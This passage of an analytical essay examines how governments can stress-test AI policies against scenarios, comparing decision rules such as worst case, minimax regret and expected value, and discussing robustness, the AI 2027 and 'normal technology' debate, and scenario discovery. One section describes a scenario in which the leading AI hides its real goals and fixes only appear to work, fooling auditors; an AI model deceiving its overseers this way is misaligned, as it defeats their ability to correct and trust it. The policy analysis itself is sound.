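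Using the same headings for every scenario was a good way to make them comparable, but DHSC left out the decentralised future. The three scenarios it chose score 3, 1 and 2 for distribution, and Open Frontier, the only one that scores 5, is not among them. DHSC also reinterpreted the distribution uncertainty as access, meaning whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale and whom it would depend on. Those are sensible questions for a health department, but they don't test whether a plan for hospitals would survive in a world where anyone can download a powerful model and use it to attack one. The case study also names no policy that DHSC adopted, changed or dropped as a result, so it is evidence that officials use the scenarios but not that the scenarios improve decisions.

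Other uses are older or have nothing to do with AI. GO-Science ran a stress-testing workshop for the Environment Agency and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, using four scenarios about wireless technology, to make environmental monitoring more resilient. The most formal British practice is in electricity. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reports that National Grid analyses every year which network improvements to begin, and uses a mathematical rule to compare them across scenarios. Because the comparison is numerical, analysts can see exactly how a choice between policies depends on the rule.

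### Three policies and two worlds

Suppose a government wants to prevent serious harm from AI without letting any company or state gain unchecked power. It is considering three policies:

- an agreement among the main AI-producing countries to restrict the release of model weights (the trained parameters)
- public funding for computing power and open models
- outside audits of AI developers, combined with better defences against cyber-attacks and biological weapons

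Transformation Economy can represent the centralised world and Open Frontier the decentralised one. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10, where 10 means the government fully achieves its aim.

In the centralised world, restricting the release of weights removes the only alternative to two dominant companies. It prevents some crime, since open models still help attackers there, but it scores only 2. In the decentralised world attackers are usually ahead of defenders and can easily strip the safeguards from an open model, so an agreement that keeps the most dangerous models out of their hands scores 9. (This is generous, since earlier copies would still be available.)

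Public computing does the reverse, scoring 9 in the centralised world and 4 in the decentralised one. In the centralised world, it lets universities, hospitals and small companies build and examine AI without permission from the two companies. In the decentralised world, AI is already cheap and competition is fierce, so the spending adds little freedom and gives attackers some better models.

The third policy scores 6 in both worlds for different reasons. In the centralised world, auditors can inspect both companies thoroughly, but they don't reduce the companies' market power. In the decentralised world, there are hundreds of developers and auditors miss most of them, so nearly all the benefit comes from the cyber and biological defences.

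| Policy | Centralised | Decentralised | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict release of weights | 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Fund public computing and open models | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Audits and defences | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If the government regards 5 as acceptable, audits and defences are robust and the other two policies are contingent. A policy can also be poor in both worlds. If Britain alone restricted the release of weights, its law would barely affect models from China or the United States, and might score 2 in the centralised world and 3 in the decentralised one. The score is 3 rather than 9 only because of who is supposed to act, so it matters that a policy is stated exactly before it is scored.

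### Four rules for choosing

Let *V*(*x*, *s*) be the score of policy *x* in scenario *s*. There are four common ways to choose a policy from a table of these scores.

| Rule | What to work out for each policy *x* | What to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | *W*(*x*) = min over *s* of *V*(*x*, *s*) | The policy with the largest *W* |
| Smallest maximum regret | *M*(*x*) = max over *s* of [*B*(*s*) − *V*(*x*, *s*)], where *B*(*s*) is the best score any policy gets in *s* | The policy with the smallest *M* |
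| Threshold | Whether *V*(*x*, *s*) ≥ *t* for every *s* | Any policy that passes |
| Expected value | *E*(*x*) = sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × *V*(*x*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of *s* | The policy with the largest *E* |

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) trace the first rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, the second to Leonard Savage and the third to Herbert Simon, who observed that people often look for an option that is good enough rather than the best. Starr's looser form of the threshold rule measures the share of scenarios in which a policy passes. With two scenarios, that share can only be none, half or all, so it adds little.

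On the scores above, audits and defences win under the first two rules. Their worst score is 6, against 4 for public computing and 2 for restricting release. The best score in each world is 9, so the largest regret is 7 for restricting release (in the centralised world), 5 for public computing (in the decentralised world) and 3 for audits and defences (in both). The result of the threshold rule depends on *t*. At 5 only audits and defences pass, at 4 public computing passes as well, and at 7 nothing does. An official who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore decide the result.

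McPhail and his co-authors suggest choosing the rule to fit the decision. A threshold suits a hard requirement, such as a city's need for enough water. Regret suits decisions where people worry about paying for something they turn out not to need. Rules that concentrate on bad scenarios suit decisions where failure would be severe. By this reasoning, a government might apply a threshold to hospitals' emergency systems, regret to spending on public computing, and a worst-case rule to biological weapons. If one policy is better than another in every scenario, all these rules will rank the two the same way, so the choice of rule matters only when neither policy is better in every scenario. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which tries five measures on a policy for Europe's energy transition, argues for using several because each captures a different aspect of robustness.

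### What the odds change

Expected value gives a different answer. Let *p* be the probability of the centralised world. Restricting release is then worth 9 − 7*p* on average, public computing is worth 4 + 5*p*, and audits and defences are worth 6 whatever happens. The first two are equal when

9 − 7*p* = 4 + 5*p*, so *p* = 5/12

and both are then worth about 6.08. If the centralised world is less likely than that, restricting release is worth more than 6.08, and if it is more likely, public computing is. One of them is always ahead of audits and defences. The policy that wins on worst case and on regret is therefore never the best on expected value, whatever the odds.

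How much this matters depends on how confident the government is. At *p* = 5/12, it gives up only about a tenth of a point or less for a guaranteed 6. GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, but it expects frontier AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. A minister who took this to mean an 80 per cent chance of the centralised world would expect 8 points from public computing, and would give up 2 of them for the guaranteed 6.

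Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios, in which no set of probabilities would justify the option that the regret rule selects. They use it to argue against the idea that treating all scenarios alike is much the same as giving them equal odds. They also explain the theory behind the conflict, citing a proof by Savage and others that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions must act as if they had probabilities in mind and were maximising an average. A rule that doesn't use probabilities will therefore break one of those conditions in some cases.

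A government may, however, care more about rising from 2 to 4 than from 7 to 9. It can express this by taking the square root of each score before averaging. Audits and defences then rank first when the chance of the centralised world is between about 35 and 45 per cent. So a cautious government can prefer them while still using probabilities, but only if it thinks the two worlds are roughly equally likely.

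Officials who dislike assigning odds may be tempted to give every scenario the same weight, but the result then depends on how the future is divided into scenarios. With one scenario for each world and even odds, public computing beats restricting release by 6.5 to 5.5. If the decentralised world is split into two versions with the same scores, and all three scenarios get a probability of one third, the chance of the centralised world falls from a half to a third. Restricting release then wins by 6.67 to 5.67, without any new evidence about AI.

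The argument for avoiding probabilities is partly political. Anderson and Zachary point out that public decisions can be worth a great deal to particular firms, so officials want a clear procedure that protects them from suspicions of favouritism. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), however, calls the evidence for the regret rule weak and objects that sparing decision-makers discomfort is a poor basis for a decision. The second objection seems unfair to the rule as mathematics, since a shortfall of 7 points is a real loss whether or not anyone feels bad about it. Its stronger objection is that the rule gives an unlikely scenario as much influence as a likely one.

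Some evidence suggests that the regret rule keeps average costs fairly low, even though it ignores the odds of each scenario. Anderson and Zachary considered two equally likely scenarios and three options, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under the regret rule, which is only slightly above the 0.325 from always choosing the option with the lowest average cost. But real policies don't have random costs, and equal odds favour a rule that ignores odds.

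### Adding a third scenario

GO-Science asks officials to consider a shock in which the checks on AI agreed by governments and leading laboratories fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses. In its Take-Off scenario, the leading AI hides its real goals, and attempts to fix it only appear to work. Suppose the government adds a third scenario along these lines, in which auditors certify a dangerous system as safe. Restricting release scores 5 because fewer people can copy and spread the system. Public computing scores 3. Audits and defences score 1 because they now mostly provide false comfort.

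| Policy | Centralised | Decentralised | Audits fail | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict release of weights | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Fund public computing and open models | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Audits and defences | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Public computing is now best under the worst-case rule, with a lowest score of 3. Audits and defences are still best under the regret rule, because the best policy in the new scenario scores only 5 and they fall 4 short of it. No policy now passes a threshold of 5. If the scenarios are equally likely, audits and defences have the lowest average score, at 4.33 against 5.33 for each of the other two policies.

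Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster in which every option does badly and the choice makes almost no difference. Under the worst-case rule, the decision would depend entirely on that disaster, whereas under the regret rule it would carry little weight, which is why planners often prefer regret. But this advantage disappears if the choice does make a difference in the disaster. If a score of 1 means that humanity loses control of AI and a score of 3 means that it probably keeps it, those 2 points matter more than anything else in the table, but a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't show this.

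Adding more scenarios doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of the extreme ones. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studied decisions about quantity, such as how much generating capacity Great Britain should buy several years ahead. Buying too little risks power cuts, and buying too much wastes money. He proved that when the cost curves are convex, meaning roughly that each further step away from the best amount costs at least as much as the last, two scenarios always determine the answer under both the worst-case and the regret rule. The other scenarios have no effect unless they become more extreme than those two.

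Suppose a government is deciding how much public computing to buy, and the best amount ranges from 10 to 50 units across five scenarios. If buying too much is as bad as buying too little by the same amount, the regret rule gives an answer of 30, regardless of the three middle scenarios. If someone adds a scenario in which the best amount is 90 units, the answer becomes 50. The rule picks the midpoint between the extremes, as Wack feared managers would, so whoever writes the two most extreme scenarios effectively sets the budget. Computer searches can test a policy in thousands of futures, but under these rules their results also depend on which extremes the analyst includes.

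### Options that nobody chooses

The regret rule has a stranger weakness, in that its choice between two policies can change when a third is replaced, even if the rule would choose neither the third policy nor its replacement. If the government replaces the international agreement in the original two-scenario table with the British law that scores 2 and 3, the best available score in the decentralised world drops from 9 to 6. Public computing then falls only 2 short of the best score there, and its largest regret is 2. Audits and defences still have a largest regret of 3, from the centralised world. The rule therefore switches from audits and defences to public computing, although neither policy's scores have changed.

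Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the clear best in at least one scenario can be made the winner under the regret rule by adding another option with suitable costs. They warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. In AI policy, a company that expected to profit from audits would have a reason to keep an ambitious international agreement on the list, with a high score in the decentralised world, even if it thought no government would ever sign it. The worst-case and expected-value rules don't have this problem because they judge each policy by its own scores.

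A government that uses regret should therefore fix the list of options before anyone scores them and include only those it could carry out. It should also repeat the calculation, removing one losing option at a time. If the winner changes, the rule does not give a clear answer.

In a workshop, however, the rule has the advantage that its result doesn't change if one group marks more harshly than another. This may happen in GO-Science's procedure, where a different group judges each scenario. Suppose the group assigned to the centralised world marks everything 2 points lower. Public computing and the package of audits and defences then tie on worst case, at 4 each, but the regrets stay the same because the best score in that world also falls by 2. Asking every group to score every scenario would be better still, though it would make the workshop longer.

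### Where the scores come from

National Grid can estimate the cost of a power line in each scenario with engineering models. Nobody has a comparable model of what an agreement on open-weight AI would do in 2030, so the scores come from people's judgement, and the choice of people matters. Officials who wrote a policy know it best but also want it to pass. Companies may understand the technology better than the government does, but they have money at stake. A mixed panel whose members write down their scores and reasons privately before any discussion would at least show how far they disagree.

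It is easy to work out how much the scores can change before the result does. In the two-scenario table, audits and defences keep their lead on worst case and on regret as long as neither of their scores falls by 2 points or more. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much about a policy in an imaginary world. A government should treat the lead as a reason to examine the policy more closely, and find out why members gave it a 3.

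Some disagreements are about values, and more evidence won't resolve them. The government in the example has two aims, to prevent harm and to keep power in check, and each score combines them. Suppose the panel had scored the two aims separately and taken the average.

| Policy | Centralised: harm | Centralised: power | Decentralised: harm | Decentralised: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict release of weights | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
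| Fund public computing and open models | 8 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Audits and defences | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

These figures produce the original scores when both aims count equally. Public computing does well on harm in the centralised world because outside researchers can find dangerous faults in systems that everyone uses. If preventing harm counts for three quarters of the score, audits and defences rise to 7 in both worlds. They still have the best worst case and the lowest regret, and they also become the best on expected value when the chance of the centralised world is between about 38 and 75 per cent. If keeping power in check counts for three quarters, they fall to 5, and public computing, which scores 9.5 and 5.5, has a better worst case and lower regret.

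So changing the weights altered the result as much as changing the rule did. Ministers or a parliament, rather than the 16 people who attended a workshop, should decide how much freedom is worth giving up for safety. An analyst can help by publishing the separate scores, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Policies too vague to fail

A policy such as "work with international partners to make AI safe and widely beneficial" would pass in any scenario, because it commits nobody to a specific action that could go wrong. A test that favours policies that pass in every scenario will therefore tend to favour vague proposals over specific ones, and officials who know how the test works will learn to write vague ones.

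This suspicion partly applies to audits and defences, because the policy doesn't say who the auditors are, what they may inspect or what happens when they find a problem. Suppose the government specifies that British inspectors may examine any developer above a certain size and stop it from releasing an unsafe model in the UK. In Transformation Economy both dominant companies are American, and the UK depends on them, so a British regulator might not dare to use its power. In Open Frontier most developers might be too small or too far away to inspect. Panel members who gave the vague version a 6 could reasonably give this one a 3 or a 4. The vague version would have met the same obstacles as soon as somebody tried to carry it out, so the specific one is no worse.

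A policy can also pass by bundling measures that help in different worlds. The package scores 6 in the centralised world mainly because of the audits, and 6 in the decentralised world mainly because of the defences. Each half might fail in one of the worlds if scored separately. There is nothing wrong with buying two kinds of protection, but a long enough list of measures will contain something useful for any future, and the government has to pay for all of it. Scores should therefore account for cost, and each part of a package should also be tested separately.

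Even then, policies that pass the test separately may not pass it together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical and unrelated projects, each of which costs 3 if one scenario occurs and saves 4 if the other does. Considered alone, each project is worth doing under the regret rule, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. When the projects are considered together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so the rule favours doing only one. A department that tests its policies one at a time could therefore choose a different programme from one that tests them all at once, even if the two agreed about every cost.

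The best protection against vagueness is to make each policy's supporters say in advance what would count as failure. For audits, this might be a dangerous model that passes inspection, or a large developer that no inspector has visited within two years. If supporters can't describe a believable future in which their policy does badly, they probably haven't specified the policy. Specific policies will more often turn out to be contingent, but a government can still prepare a contingent policy in advance and agree what would trigger it.

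## What agreement between two scenarios shows

Suppose a policy passes in both scenarios. It lets inspectors enter any large AI developer and stop it from releasing an unsafe model, and a panel concludes that this would work whether two companies control the best AI or two hundred do. The second result may add little evidence to the first, because one team usually writes both scenarios, which makes them like two witnesses who compared notes before testifying. Biologists, economists and climate scientists face the same problem when they rely on several models that they know to be partly false, and philosophers of science have long argued about what agreement between such models proves.

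### Agreement among false models

The biologist Richard Levins (1966) pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that every usable model of a population contains artificial assumptions, so a result may come from those assumptions and not from the biology. He proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify nature in different ways. If they all led to a similar result, he called it a robust theorem.

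Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He reached it with three models. One had only two kinds of environment, one had a continuous range, and one included genetics, which the other two left out.

Levins's example of a fragile theorem is more useful to readers of scenarios. A standard equation for population growth implies that populations able to grow quickly are smaller on average, and a colleague had derived the same result from a system of many predators and prey. Levins still rejected it. The two models agreed because, in both, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended to include this effect, and it may not occur in nature. Adding outside predators to the standard equation can even reverse the result.

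Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement alone proves very little. If several models imply a result and at least one of them is true, the result is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. This is a serious problem for scenario writers, since no story about 2035 will be true in every detail.

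One answer is that a model can be partly true. Let *C* be what two scenarios have in common, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the parts that differ. If a result *R* follows from *C* with *V*₁ and also from *C* with *V*₂, and either *V*₁ or *V*₂ must hold, then *C* is enough for *R*. In the inspection example, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are centralised and decentralised control, *R* is the success of the inspections, and *C* is every other assumption the scenarios share. If the two cases cover the possibilities and the reasoning in each scenario is sound, the government can stop worrying about who will control AI, but it still has to worry about whether *C* is true. Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, similarly argues that this kind of agreement can strengthen the support for a result without making the result highly probable.

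Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) concludes that, on the arguments it considers, scientists cannot infer that an interesting hypothesis about the future climate is likely to be true because present-day models agree on it. Nor can they infer that they should be significantly more confident in it. This conclusion concerns only what the agreement adds, and does not weaken the other evidence for global warming. Climate models are much more developed than AI scenarios, and climate modellers can also draw on well-established physics and check their models against past temperatures. People who write AI scenarios have much less evidence to draw on.

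Margherita Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement between models seems more impressive than it is. If scales from several manufacturers all show that she weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to be wrong in the same way. The scales agree because her weight causes the readings. Models don't measure anything, so the truth of a conclusion does not by itself explain why several models reach it. The same is true of scenarios, because events in 2035 cannot affect stories written in 2025. Two such stories can agree because of what their writers believed.

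### Agreement that rules out another explanation

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Jonah Schupbach defends a more limited role for agreement. He argues that a further result adds support when it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier results had not ruled out.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected that the movement was peculiar to that plant's large, cylindrical grains, but the pollen of other plants moved too. A vital force in living matter could still have explained this, so he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded, in line with Einstein's work of 1905, that the movement came from within the liquid. Many of these experiments were nearly identical, and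 so far from independent, but they were convincing because each changed something that a sceptic might have blamed for the movement.

The value of a second scenario depends on which objection it addresses. Some critics will say that inspections work only when there are two companies to inspect, and a decentralised scenario in which inspections also work addresses that objection. But if AI advances at the same slow pace in both scenarios, the pair doesn't address the objection that inspections work only when progress is slow enough for inspectors to keep up.

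Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that inspections work at any pace and that they work only at a slow one. Another slow scenario in which inspections succeed should not change the official's view, because both explanations predict that result. Now suppose the chance of success in a fast scenario is 90 per cent if inspections work at any pace and 30 per cent if they need a slow one. Success there would make the first explanation three times as likely as the second, so the official's confidence in it should rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

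In a scenario, the author decides whether the policy works, which is a further weakness that Brown's experiments did not have. Whenever a policy passes, one possible explanation is that the author wanted it to, and a second story by the same person can't rule that out.

### The arithmetic of a shared assumption

Two scenarios by the same team usually share assumptions about when advanced AI arrives, what it can do, how hard it is to align and how states behave, so comparing the scenarios does not test those assumptions.

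Suppose that a policy is certain to work if one shared assumption holds, and that the assumption has a probability of 0.6. If the assumption fails, the policy works with a probability of 0.3. The overall chance that it works is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

Passing in both scenarios can at best support the 1 in this sum. Adding more scenarios with the same assumption leaves the answer at 0.72.

Schupbach cites an argument by the philosopher William Wimsatt that if several methods each have the same independent chance of misleading people, the chance that all of them do so shrinks rapidly as methods are added. If each has a 28 per cent chance of misleading, two would both mislead about 8 per cent of the time, and all three of a set of three about 2 per cent. The policy above also has a 28 per cent chance of failing, but every scenario that shares the assumption will miss the failure, so adding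 scenarios doesn't reduce that chance.

Several assumptions that are each fairly safe can also be risky together. If a team makes four independent assumptions, each with a 0.8 probability of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 0.41. A policy that is certain to work if they all hold, and has a 0.3 chance of working otherwise, has an overall chance of about 0.59.

The government can do better by studying the assumption or by preparing for its failure. If research raised the assumption's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the policy's chance of working would rise to 0.86. The research might also lower the assumption's probability, which would be just as useful to know. If instead a new scenario in which the assumption fails led to changes that raised the policy's chance of working there from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall chance would be 0.84.

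### When opponents agree

Agreement between people who reject each other's assumptions can be better evidence. The clearest case in AI policy involves *AI 2027* and two of its critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, much as electricity and the internet did, because companies and institutions take time to adopt a technology even when it works. They want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They also argue that drastic measures based on the belief that superintelligent AI will be hard to control would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

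The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor and disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor used part of a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

Two months later both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It grew out of a July workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* then revised it with Kapoor and Narayanan until they all accepted it.

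Much of the agreement between the two sides depends on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both think that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

Both sides agree that developers should disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and after training. They agree that governments should hire enough technical experts to follow the industry, strengthen protection for whistleblowers, and protect outside researchers who study AI safety. They also think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use them against cyber-attacks. Their reasons or expectations clearly differ on three of the agreed policies.

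| Policy | *AI 2027* side | "Normal technology" side |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI development more open | AI that automates AI research could improve explosively, and secrecy would prevent oversight | Real-world bottlenecks will probably prevent an explosion, but openness is useful anyway |
| Fund research on alignment | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will probably fail against superhuman AI | Helpful, though other controls can also manage the effects of AI |
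| Keep AI from controlling critical systems | People might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe | Controlling AI systems will remain a job for people |

The two groups of authors still disagree about where AI is heading. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory alone because it will need repeated contact with the real world, and that this need limits the pace of progress.

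### How much the opponents' agreement proves

Suppose that audits pass in both endings of *AI 2027*. A critic could say that audits matter only because AI is about to automate its own improvement, which happens in both. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect such automation to lead to superintelligence, yet they want audits too. Their support rules out the critic's explanation, much as Brown's minerals ruled out a vital force. In the earlier sum, their support is evidence about the 0.3, the chance that the policy works if the shared assumption fails. If their reasons convinced a government to raise that figure to 0.7, the overall chance would rise from 0.72 to 0.88. Both sides had also criticised each other in public, so neither is likely to support audits out of a private wish to see the other's policies succeed.

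Still, their agreement falls well short of showing that the policies are, in their words, "sensible in any possible future world". One reason is that the policies are so general that two people can both support independent audits but disagree completely about whether an auditor may stop a release. The joint text also takes no position on restricting open-weight models or on merging AI projects, the two policies most affected by the choice between centralised and decentralised AI. Its authors were looking for common ground, so the hardest questions are probably missing.

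Most of the two sides' proposals also share the assumption that the government can hire experts, understand what companies report and act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan have since given a reason to doubt this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they partly blame sclerosis in the American federal government for its failure to invest in resilience. If the government is too slow to repair its own computer systems, it may also be too slow to act on an auditor's report.

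Other people in the debate would reject some of the agreed points. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one prominent text from each of three groups: people worried about human extinction, accelerationists who want to develop AI as fast as possible, and critical scholars who focus on present harms. Marc Andreessen's accelerationist manifesto treats regulators as obstacles, so its supporters would probably oppose compulsory audits. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which represents the critical scholars in the comparison, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they work. Its members might well dispute that the spread of AI is generally good. One text can't represent a whole movement, but the comparison shows that there are positions besides those of *AI 2027* and "normal technology".

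Both sides agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder. Although people chose the problem and mathematics is only part of science, the forecast already looks too cautious.

Both sides also expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. The team's median dates were then 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than when *AI 2027* was published. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The two sides had made similar forecasts for different reasons, and the *AI 2027* team has since moved to earlier dates. The shared policies have held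 up better than the shared forecasts, because faster progress gives governments more reason to want openness and technical expertise.

### What disagreement shows

Corey Dethier, another philosopher who writes about climate models, thinks the problem is relying on agreement rather than the models themselves, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. For paired scenarios, one such way is to look at where a policy passes in one scenario and fails in the other.

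Schupbach describes a case from biology in which disagreement between results settled whether a structure was real. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-like structures called mesosomes. When biologists prepared their samples in other ways, the structures did not always appear, and scientists concluded that the original preparation had created them. A hundred more images made in the original way would have shown the same structures without revealing the mistake.

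If two scenarios differ in a single premise and a policy fails in only one of them, the policy's success depends on that premise. For example, if restricting open-weight models fails only in the centralised scenario, its success depends on who controls AI.

A government can also use disagreement between the scenarios to decide what is worth finding out. Suppose that restricting open-weight models has a 90 per cent chance of working in the decentralised world and a 20 per cent chance in the centralised one, while audits have a 60 per cent chance in both. If the two worlds are equally likely, restriction has a 55 per cent chance of working overall, so audits are the better choice. But a government that could learn which world was coming would choose restriction in the decentralised world and audits in the centralised one, and would have a 75 per cent chance of success. Learning this could therefore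 raise its chance of success by up to 15 percentage points. If restriction had a 55 per cent chance in both worlds, audits would be the better choice in either, and learning which was coming would not help.

The remaining dispute over "normal technology" is useful in the same way. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose relying on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, because it depends on a single chokepoint. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. Someone who expects superhuman AI to overcome every defence will find this unconvincing, and may see nonproliferation as the only option. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether hospitals, banks and software companies can strengthen their defences as fast as AI improves. Researchers can start to measure that now, for example by recording how long organisations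 take to repair flaws that AI has found. The people who wrote the joint text are also working on measurements that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives.

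## The futures that two scenarios leave out

A pair of scenarios tests a policy in only two of many possible futures. GO-Science describes the future of AI with six critical uncertainties. If each had only two settings, high and low, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a pair of scenarios would cover two of them. On the five-point scale that GO-Science uses, there are 5⁶ = 15,625. Many of these are internally inconsistent or differ too little to matter, but a policy could fail in any of the others, and testing it against the two scenarios might not reveal this.

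### When two extremes are enough

Suppose that the only uncertainty is how widely control of AI spreads, and let *s* measure it from 0 (one developer) to 1 (hundreds). If policy *x* scores *V*(*x*, *s*), the two ends reveal its worst score as long as

*V*(*x*, *s*) ≥ min[*V*(*x*, 0), *V*(*x*, 1)] for every *s* between 0 and 1

The policy must never do worse between the two scenarios than it does in the worse of them. It meets this condition if its score rises steadily as control spreads, falls steadily, or rises and then falls. It fails the condition if its score somewhere in between dips below its score in both scenarios, and testing only the two scenarios can't show whether that happens.

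Regret can be largest in the middle even without a dip, because it also depends on the other policies. In the earlier two-scenario example, audits and defences scored 6 at both ends, 3 short of the best. Suppose they also score 6 halfway, where some policy that is poor at both ends scores 10. Their largest regret is then 4, in a future that nobody wrote about. (This can't happen if every policy's score changes in a straight line from one end to the other.)

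When several things are uncertain, a pair of scenarios can miss the worst case even if a policy never does worse in the middle of a range than at both ends. Defences against AI-enabled attacks probably work less well as AI becomes more capable and as more people have it. If so, the worst case is very capable AI that many people have. None of GO-Science's five scenarios scores high on both capability and distribution, so a government could test its defences in all five and still miss that case.

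### A close race among three developers

The middle of the range could plausibly be the most dangerous part. A single developer has no rival to beat, and if there are hundreds, each has little chance of being first, whatever it does. But if three developers are close together, any of them might win by finishing a few weeks sooner, so each has a strong reason to skip safety tests.

A simple economic model of contests shows the same pattern. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth 100 and there are *n* equal, self-interested competitors, each will spend 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Spending here can stand for the safety a developer gives up to go faster.

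| Developers | Given up by each | Given up by all together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

If the danger depends on how careless the leading developers are, it peaks with two developers and is nearly as high with three. If it depends on the total carelessness of all developers, it keeps growing with their number, and a scenario with 200 developers would show it at its worst. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, which may be false for AI. An intermediate number of developers is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous, but an analyst needs a reason to leave that case out.

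Authors can easily overlook the three-developer race because most people would call it centralised, and a story about one dominant company may seem to cover it. However, the main danger in the race is haste, whereas with one dominant company it is abuse of power. Veld's scenario of rival AI companies is a rare attempt to write about such a race.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, raises a similar problem about countries. It divides the US-China rivalry into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. A pair of scenarios that contrasted an American monopoly with a balance between two AGI powers would leave out the first two phases. Yet the report recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, a question that belongs to those phases. The report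 relies on what CNAS calls informed speculation, so it is a good reason to write a scenario about those phases but not evidence of how dangerous they are.

### Searching for the futures in which a policy fails

The main alternative to choosing a few scenarios in advance is robust decision making. Lempert and Popper trace it to RAND in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steven Bankes, a computer scientist, was studying how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about matters such as future wars. In their 2003 book for RAND, the three asked which actions today will serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

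Scenario planners usually write the futures first and then test a policy in them, whereas analysts using robust decision making start with a policy and look for futures in which it fails. They build or borrow a computer model, choose a range for each uncertain input, and run the policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations. Then they look for what the failures have in common, compare how the candidate policies trade one goal against another, and redesign the policies to remove the weaknesses. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, analysts can repeat these steps until they have a policy that is robust enough. In a later version of the method, a computer first searches for promising policies to test.

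*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts using a model to test a policy across many futures with the usual practice of using one to describe a single best-estimate future. This is still hard, because the model has to be roughly right about what the policy would do in each future, even though it doesn't have to predict which one will happen.

### Scenario discovery

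A minister cannot use the results of thousands of runs until somebody summarises them. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for sets of conditions that may lead to unacceptable results. Bryant and Lempert published the best-known account in 2010. The algorithm describes the failures with a "box", a few simple limits such as "between two and five developers". This box becomes the scenario, and an author can write a story about it.

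Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, gives three measures of a good box. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. Density is the share of runs inside it that are failures. Interpretability is the number of inputs the box restricts, and fewer is better.

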